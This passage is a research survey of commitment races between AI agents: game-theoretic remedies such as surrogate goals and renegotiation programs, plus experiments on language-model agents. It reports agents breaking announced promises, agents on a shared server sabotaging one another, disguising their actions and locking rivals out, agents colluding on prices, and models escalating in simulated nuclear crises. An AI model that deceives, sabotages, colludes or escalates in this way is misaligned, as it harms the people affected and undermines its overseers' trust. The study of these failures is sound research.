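Now suppose that everyone can deploy a contract, in order, starting with the first vendor and ending with the buyer. The first vendor's contract sets its price in three steps:

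1. If any other vendor has committed to a price other than 1, charge 0.
2. Otherwise, if the buyer has committed to buy here and make a side payment of 1, charge 0.
3. Otherwise, charge 1.

If another vendor commits to charging 0.50, the first vendor's price drops to zero and the buyer takes the free popsicle. The other vendor sells nothing, so it gains nothing by refusing to charge 1. Once all the other vendors charge 1, the buyer gains nothing by walking on and may as well make the side payment. The first vendor gets 1 instead of 0.10, and the buyer gets 0 instead of 0.90.

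The buyer and the other vendors are only just willing to comply, but the first vendor could give them more reason to by leaving the buyer a small gain and paying the other vendors small bribes. In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach did not think anyone could yet carry out this attack, partly because of limits on what blockchain programs could do. They wanted designers to find a defence while the problem was still theoretical.

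If the first contract is worth this much, the race will shift from thinking quickly to controlling the order in which the system records commitments. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that miners see pending transactions and decide their order, so they can profit by inserting their own just before or after someone else's. They expect AI agents to try to become the leader by similar means, for instance by flooding a network so that rivals' commitments don't get through.

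### Games that commitments do not change

Some games are immune to such attacks. In the 2023 paper, Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if the players' equilibrium payoffs stay the same when all players can make conditional commitments, in any order. Games in which everyone already gets their favourite outcome are resilient. But if one player has a coin and the other can blow up the world, the game is vulnerable, because the second player can commit to destroying it unless given the coin.

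They also analyse two designs for an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In the first, both sides pay a deposit and the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the file or other item being sold. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the service checks the item against the fingerprint, and a buyer who complained falsely loses their deposit.

Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 30. In an honest trade, the buyer gains 40. But a seller who commits first can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer has bound itself to make a false complaint. The buyer complies, because it then gets the item and loses the deposit, for a gain of 10, whereas refusing would get it a refund and no gain. The seller earns the same as in an honest trade, so the attack appeals only to a seller with at least a slight wish to do harm. Landis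 and Schwartzbach assume the seller has such a wish.

This attack works only because the buyer can also make commitments, which exposes it to the threat. If only the other party could commit, the buyer could not bind itself to complain falsely, and the design would be safe.

In the second design, an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes settles disputes. A false complaint could then cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to force one. With suitable deposits, the threat not to deliver also becomes too weak to work, so this design is immune.

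Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is immune when a given number of players can commit is still immune when fewer can. The reverse is false, as the first escrow design shows. Someone testing a marketplace for AI agents would therefore have to let every participant commit, because testing them one at a time could miss an attack. Such a test is quick for two players who see each other's moves, but there is probably no practical method for large games in general.

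### Threatening only if a stated split is refused

An agent can use a conditional commitment to promote peace by attaching a reasonable offer to its threat. Clifton proposes that the agent commit to carrying out the threat only if its rival rejects a stated split of the prize.

Suppose two agents want a prize worth 100. If only one makes an unconditional threat, it takes the whole prize. If neither does, they share it equally, and if both do, they carry out their threats and lose 200 each. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each threatens 20% of the time and expects 40, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. If both make commitments based on the same split, neither has to carry out its threat.

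Clifton calls this mechanism brittle because it fails if the agents have different standards of fairness or slightly different estimates of the payoffs. He suggests committing to a bargaining procedure instead, such as alternating offers, which would give the agents a chance to find and settle the disagreement.

A longer procedure does not help against a rival that has already made an unconditional threat. The careful agent has bound itself to fight anyone who refuses the split, so both agents lose 200. The careful agent therefore has a reason to hurry, as the likely victims do in Kokotajlo's argument.

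The agent could add an exception to its commitment for a rival that is already bound. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers this in its 2026 agenda, using a case where two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource and neither can check what the other has done until later. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it found that the other's was incompatible. But a rival that knew about this promise could demand more and wait for the other system to give way, so both may keep their demands unconditional.

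### Making the clash milder

The Center's agenda focuses on the "safe Pareto improvement", a remedy introduced by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that doesn't require agents to agree on what is fair. It changes how agents bargain so that every side does at least as well as before, whatever strategies they started with. Typically the agents make the same demands but replace the fight that follows a disagreement with something less destructive.

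Two sides about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. In the earlier dispute between two evenly matched sides over a prize of 100, each expected 30 from a fight, but a lottery would give each 50 on average. The two sides have to agree on the odds, and Clifton suggests they might use a simulator they both trust.

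A surrogate goal protects an agent against threats. In Clifton's example, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose the target first modifies itself to care about a worthless digital token as much as it cares about its assets, and the threatener would lose slightly less than 2 by destroying the token. The threatener then does better by threatening the token instead of the assets. If negotiations fail, it destroys the token, which has no value under the target's original goals. The target has to give in to threats against the token as readily as to threats against its assets, or the threatener will go back to threatening the assets.

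A third version is a renegotiation program, which adds a second stage to an agent's original program. If the original programs clash and both agents have added this stage, the programs look for an outcome that is better for both agents and switch to it if both accept it. The two scheduling assistants could switch to slot 3, where each gets 1 instead of 0.

#### Why an agent would agree to it

Renegotiating after a clash can benefit both sides, but an agent's willingness to renegotiate might still weaken its position beforehand if rivals respond by being tougher on it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each agent is willing to use a renegotiation program if it is certain that rivals won't punish it for doing so, assuming that it prefers to renegotiate when it expects the same payoff either way.

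The agents still have to settle on the same improvement, which could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list a set of outcomes it would accept and adjust that list to the other program. They show that, if they also assume rivals won't punish a longer list of a particular kind, each agent can count on at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is no worse than conceding completely. An agent can safely offer to fall back to this point because its rival gets no more there than by conceding, and so has no reason to hold out for that fallback.

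In Chicken, the worst payoff in an efficient outcome is −1, for swerving while the other drives on. Two drivers with these programs would lose at most 1 each when their plans clash, instead of 10. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents can end up doing no better than this minimum.

Making a crash milder could lead drivers to take more risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. Normally each driver drives on 10% of the time and loses 0.1 on average. If drivers kept driving on at the same rate but lost only 1 in a crash, their average loss would fall to 0.01. But if a driver loses no more in a crash than by swerving while the other drives on, they have nothing to lose by driving on. If both drivers then always drive on, they crash every time and lose 1 each, ten times their average loss before crashes were made milder.

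The Center therefore expects agents to accept such an arrangement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands. It is considering two definitions of this condition. The first requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether its rival takes part. The second is stricter and also requires that the agent would have made the same demands if it had never expected its rival to take part. A rival might be able to check the first by reading the agent's program, but the second concerns decisions that developers may have made years earlier.

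The guarantees also assume that agents can read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time. The Center questions the beliefs that the guarantees require. Agents might judge one another by rough signs instead of reading code, and an agent that refuses to renegotiate might then bargain harder against those that are willing. A guaranteed fallback might also encourage a rival to be more aggressive in the renegotiation. The Center thinks that attaching conditions to the fallback would solve this, but has not yet confirmed it.

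### A waiting period

Agents could also agree to record all their commitments in a shared registry, where each commitment becomes final only after a delay. Suppose driver A posts a commitment to drive on, and driver B posts the same commitment a second later, before seeing A's. If both commitments were final immediately, they would crash. With a one-minute delay, B has time to see that A was first, and can tell the registry to withdraw B's commitment if A keeps its own. A can then drive on while B swerves.

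Three rules prevent a new race during that minute. Each driver submits a sealed final decision, so it cannot gain by announcing early that it will stand firm. Anyone who learns a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages drivers from revealing theirs. A decision can depend only on commitments that become final before it does, so the second driver can respond to the first but not the other way round.

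The waiting period also gives agents time to improve on a hasty plan. Suppose driving on alone is worth 10 to A, while B would lose 20 by swerving because it would damage its car. If both stopped, and B publicly admitted defeat and paid A 1, A would get 11 and B would lose only 1. To make this deal, A has to be able to withdraw on condition that B keeps its later promise, so the registry would need an exception that B can grant.

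With separate deadlines, the registry prevents the crash, but whoever posts first still has an advantage. A common freeze time, when every posted commitment becomes final, would remove that advantage. But with no second mover, neither driver is the obvious one to yield. Two drivers with fixed commitments are then playing the original game again, in which they crash 1% of the time. If they can submit conditional programs by the deadline, they are in the setting DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, where a renegotiation program could limit the damage of a clash.

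Any waiting period fails if agents can bind themselves more quickly somewhere else. A driver could also get round the sealed decisions by having a trusted intermediary submit its decision and keep the contents secret. If the intermediary is known to be reliable, the driver's public announcement becomes credible before the deadline. Some drivers may stand firm after posting second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Whoever runs the registry could also favour some agents over others, as miners do.

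### What has to come before the race

A registry has to be in place before agents begin to commit, because it can't undo commitments they have already made elsewhere. It would also be easier to set up early, when agents don't yet know which of them can commit fastest and so have more reason to accept a waiting period. An agent that knows it is faster than its rivals has a reason to oppose one.

The Center notes that surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, which gives it a reason to keep its demands moderate. It has no such reason if it sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target something it considers worthless.

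An agent may be able to add renegotiation to its program later without changing its original demands, as long as it does so before the fight begins and hasn't already bound itself to refuse. But no one has shown that agents would still want to renegotiate when one of them moves first, and the Center warns that an agent that waits too long could lose the chance.

In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), agents can make partial commitments early and postpone their actual demands until they have learned more. An agent might first adopt a surrogate goal, or bind itself to treat both sides impartially. It might also refuse to look at its rival's commitments until it can make the commitment it wants, though DiGiovanni warns that the rival might do the same.

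Developers could rule out some of these remedies by accident. In one of the Center's examples, a developer takes the sensible precaution of forbidding its AI system to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then kills every human, and no one is left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach a human. It thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but it is not confident enough to say that developers can ignore the risk. It also warns that training AI systems to avoid hasty commitments could make them delay commitments that would prevent a conflict.

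## How current AI agents handle promises, threats and rivalry

Researchers have begun to test language models, the systems behind most AI agents, in games like those in earlier sections. The models have made promises, fought over a server and played national leaders in nuclear crises. The results give some evidence about whether AI agents can tell a binding commitment from talk and whether they give way to a determined rival. There is much less evidence about whether agents would hurry to commit first, because the experimenters nearly always fixed the order of moves or had both sides move at the same time.

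### Promises without a penalty

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would keep promises made as cheap talk in six games, each played once. The researchers wrote the promises themselves. They told each model the rules, what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked it to privately choose an action that would maximize its own payoff.

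The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. In one of the games, everyone loses 5 unless somebody volunteers. A volunteer gets 0, and the others get 1. A player that has promised to volunteer can therefore back out and gain 1 without harming anyone, provided another player keeps the same promise. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so was profitable and harmless, as in this example, and 38.4% of the time when it was profitable but would hurt the group.

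A purely self-interested player would break an unenforced promise whenever it gained by doing so, just as the threatener in the three-step game let a refusal go unpunished. The models came fairly close to this when breaking a promise would harm nobody else, but they often kept the promise when others would suffer. In their explanations, they seldom mentioned that they were breaking a promise. The models had not chosen these promises, so the experiment may underestimate how much weight they give to promises they make themselves.

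In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of each game. In each round, every agent made a private plan, took its turn announcing an action to the others, received their announcements and then chose an action.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In single-model groups, Claude broke 0% to 61.9% of its announcements, depending on the game, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama broke 10.2% to 98.6%. Where breaches were most common, agents had already described more than 90% of them in their private plans.

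A game about a shared restaurant bill shows why the number of broken promises can mislead. Five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, and an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets a net 3 points. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each gets 2.

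GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second.

### Agents that take talk as binding

The models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent at a table with four Claude agents, Llama tended to order the cheap dish after the Claude agents announced that they would, but the Claude agents ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama earned 0.82 and the others 2.37.

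These payoffs are consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about half the rounds with Claude and a third with GPT-5.2. The gap lasted through all ten rounds. It grew when Llama announced last, because Llama then had more false announcements to act on. Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. Both earned 2 throughout, and by the fourth round both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish.

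An agent like Llama would give way to a rival that had not committed itself to anything. Its rivals would then have a reason to make demands early and often, but no reason to bind themselves to those demands. An agent that has learned to ignore announcements might make the more dangerous mistake of ignoring a real commitment, and the two agents would clash. The experiment did not include any binding commitments, so it cannot show whether Claude or GPT-5.2 would make this mistake. The gaps were also much smaller in the other games, where agents that ignored announcements gained less from others following them.

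### Talk can steady play without making threats credible

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied four small open models, each playing ten-round matches against a copy of itself. In half of the matches, each agent sent one sentence before every move. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and background story, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five.

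One of the games, Snowdrift, has the same order of payoffs as Chicken. An agent gets 5 for driving on while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving while the other drives on, and 0 if they crash. Without messages, nearly all pairs of Qwen 2.5 agents changed their actions every round. In most pairs, both agents swerved in one round and crashed in the next. They averaged 1.5, half of what they could have gotten by always swerving.

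Messages moved play in all four games toward mutual cooperation, but only partly because of their content. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with an unrelated sentence in place of the other agent's message, the expected rate of switching still fell by about 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the real message. For another model, Falcon, the unrelated sentence reduced switching as much as the real message did. Some of this reduction therefore came from having extra text in the prompt, rather than from the message's credibility.

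Steadier behaviour is easier for a rival to predict, and Kokotajlo argues that an agent can gain by being predictable if the rival responds by giving way. The agents in this experiment mostly became predictably cooperative. The experiment did not test whether an agent could use a message to convince its rival that it would drive on.

### Being told that the other side is bound

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a commitment. It contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios on topics such as weapons, elections and medicine, including 379 with the structure of Chicken. Without any special arrangement, both sides swerved in an average of 77% of the Chicken scenarios across 15 models. The figure was 97% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27% for Qwen3 8B.

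The researchers then told six of the models that the other party had signed a binding contract, with penalties, to take the action that was best for both sides. In Chicken, where that action was swerving, crashes rose from 6% to 38%. When the researchers instead told the models that the other party had sent a non-binding promise to swerve, the crash rate was 26%.

These crashes are partly a product of the experiment's design. A model answered separately for each driver, and both times it was told that the other driver was bound to swerve, which made driving on the best response. The researchers then combined the two answers and counted a crash, although two drivers really bound by contract to swerve could not have crashed. The result still shows that the models, as followers, took advantage of a rival's commitment to yield, and did so more often when they believed the commitment was binding.

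The contracts in Cobben and colleagues' study always committed the other party to the cooperative action, so the study did not test whether a model swerves when its rival is bound to drive on. That result would be more useful for the theory. Models also could not choose to sign a contract. Across all the games, contracts increased the share of choices that were best for both sides by only 3 percentage points, while private advice from a trusted mediator increased it by 31.

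Messages made the small models in Lorè and colleagues' study more cooperative, but made crashes more common in the ten-round matches. One likely reason is repetition. An agent that exploits a promise to swerve in a ten-round match can expect the other to respond in the next round, while the models in Lorè and colleagues' single-round scenarios had no next round to consider. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different models.

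### Three agents with incompatible jobs

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a conflict between AI agents over a shared program. Three copies of the same model had access to one server, and each had to rewrite the program in a different language, so at most one could succeed. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and observed each run for up to four hours.

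All the models it tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, in which one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, in which all but one gave up;
- truce, in which all agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way; and
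- no settlement.

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed what they had planted and asked a human to decide.

More skilled agents were not always less aggressive. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic classified runs by how they ended and counted these as truces, so a high truce rate can include runs that began aggressively.

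Locking out a rival is more like a surprise attack than a commitment, because it removes the rival's options rather than the agent's own. These lockouts caused limited harm because the agent that imposed them could reverse them. If it had also destroyed its own ability to restore access, the later negotiation could not have ended the same way.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test the program in each language and declare the best performer the winner. The losers then gave up the task their users had set. The agents devised this conditional commitment themselves, and nothing appears to have enforced it. The familiar dispute over fairness also recurred, as one agent looked for a test that the others would accept as neutral but that its own language would probably win.

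The three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another. But copies can also make the same mistake at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all stopped cooperating at once. Copies that reason alike about when to commit might therefore pick the same moment.

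Agents also overcrowded a shared resource when they had no way to coordinate. Anthropic had them submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This resembles the earlier contest for computing time, in which rivals spend effort on claims that mostly offset each other.

A pricing task had the opposite effect. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents the same costs and told each to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's public prices to the penny. That fits the earlier price market, where sellers gain from restraint.

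### Simulated nuclear crises

Work on AI models in wargames goes back at least to 2024, when Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts (recounted in Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). In Payne's own simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then acted simultaneously, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. They chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

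Threats seldom worked. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to attacks, and after 18% of moves that used tactical nuclear weapons or anything more severe. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of moves.

Like the retaliation by the students in Berlin, this counts against Kokotajlo's assumption that followers give way. But agents that wrongly expected their rivals to back down would still commit, and would end up in a fight.

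Payne's results may not generalise that far. He gave the models roles in a crisis, including that of a risk-seeking leader, and every game produced a winner. A concession moved a player toward defeat, whereas swerving in Chicken avoids the worst outcome. The models also faced no real losses from nuclear war. And because both sides moved at once, neither could commit first and wait for the other to respond.

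When Claude chose low-level actions, they matched what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle range it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Understating a move is the opposite of commitment, because a commitment works only if the other side can see it.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. The simulation occasionally made actions more extreme by accident, and it turned this campaign into all-out war. The shift from restraint to attack fits the chain-store game, in which a reputation loses its value near the end. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not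 fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

Payne also concludes that strong mutual credibility can speed up conflict instead of preventing it. The evidence is one game between two copies of each model:

| Players | Credibility of each side | Turn on which they reached the nuclear level | Length of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, both sides | High | 4 | 7 turns |
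| GPT-5.2, both sides | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash, both sides | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

The two Claude agents escalated quickly, but the pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level even sooner. The two GPT-5.2 agents had high credibility, and their game ran to the maximum length. Three games are not enough to separate the effect of credibility from the differences between the models.

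### A race to develop AI

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play a simplified race between AI companies. In each round, a company either develops safely and advances 1 step or develops unsafely and advances 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players do not know when it will end. The company ahead at the end wins 100, and tied companies share it. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds the winner played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

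Even at the highest risk, a company gains by getting slightly ahead. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. If two companies always play safely, each earns 1 a round and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them plays unsafely once, it wins the whole prize but has a 10% chance of a setback. It earns about 99 on average, and the other company is left with 8.6. Each company therefore has a strong reason to play unsafely once, and to do so again if its rival does the same.

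Models differed widely in how often they played unsafely over the first five rounds of the two-player race. The figure for human players comes from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The best predictor of behavior also varied. For people and Claude Sonnet 5 it was the rival's previous move, for GPT-5-nano the distance between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models the level of risk. A single impatient competitor could draw an agent into a race if the agent rushes when its rival does, but might not if the agent responds mainly to risk.

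A low rate of unsafe play may reflect a model's failure to work out the reward for getting ahead rather than good judgment. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time, and expected payoffs only 16.7% of the time. The researchers did not give the larger models this test.

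Progress in this race is permanent, like a sunk investment, but a company can change course in every round. It cannot commit itself to playing unsafely for the rest of the race and prove that commitment to its rival.

### The choice that experiments leave out

None of these experiments lets an agent decide when to buy a commitment that it cannot undo. No such experiment on language models is known, though one may exist. In the closest work, agents do not control the timing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies bargaining between buyers and sellers, but the experimenters decide which side proposes first. In the games in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents choose whether to make conditional commitments, but they must do so before anyone acts.

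An experiment on the race to commit could use the payoffs from the Berlin student experiment. If one agent commits and the other gives way, the leader earns 72 and the follower earns 36. If neither commits, each earns 64, and if both do, each earns nothing. An agent could commit in any of ten periods, but would lose 4 for each period it committed before the tenth, to represent the value of the thinking it had skipped.

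An agent with no rival should wait until the tenth period and earn 72. If both agents can commit, and each learns immediately when the other has, each would rather move just before its rival, as in the earlier race to adopt a new technology. If both try in the same period, the software picks one at random and tells the other before that agent is bound. Purely self-interested agents should make the first commitment within the first three periods, when leading is worth at most 44. The difference between the date of this first commitment and the date chosen by an agent without a rival would measure how much rivalry speeds up commitment.

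Several versions of the game are needed to interpret that difference. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a template for some of them. It compares games in which only one side can commit, both commit at once, or one commits after seeing the other's commitment. Adding a free choice of timing would give the following set:

| Who can commit, and when | What the result would show |
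|---|---|
| Nobody | What agents earn without commitments |
| One agent, at any time | When an agent commits if it has no rival to fear |
| One agent and then the other, in a fixed order | Whether followers give way, and what leading is really worth |
| Both, at any time, with immediate news | Whether rivalry makes agents commit earlier |
| Both, at any time, with news one period late | How often haste ends in a clash |
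| Both, at any time, with the follower earning 80 | Whether agents hurry even when it pays to come second |

The fixed-order version matters most for interpreting the others. If followers retaliate, as many of the Berlin students did, leading may be worth less than 64, and an agent that declines to race has understood the game. The last version guards against wrongly attributing racing to fear. If agents rush to commit even when following has the higher payoff, fear is not the reason. They may have misread the rules, or they may tend to act when given the chance.

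The software should enforce the commitment by removing the agent's later options. If the prompt only says that a contract is binding, as in Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, the model is still free to choose as before. The experimenters could then repeat each game with an unenforced announcement in place of the commitment. Agents like Llama in the restaurant game might respond to both in the same way, and agents that have learned to discount talk might wrongly ignore both.

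Before the game, each agent should work out the payoffs for several combinations of moves, so that experimenters can tell whether an agent that doesn't race has miscalculated. The experimenters should also vary the wording and labels, since Pham and colleagues found that these can change play even when the rules stay the same. They should match copies of one model against each other and against different models, because copies may choose the same period. About 140 games of each version would be enough to distinguish a clash rate of 5% from one of 15% four times out of five.

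A fixed charge of 4 per period is an artificial substitute for thought. In a second experiment, agents could start without knowing the market's size and receive a clue about it each period. Committing early would then lead to worse decisions, as in Kokotajlo's argument, and the experimenters could see whether agents commit before they know enough to choose well. They could also add a small chance that an operator cancels a commitment, or a waiting period before it becomes final, and measure whether either change reduces clashes or only encourages more agents to try committing.
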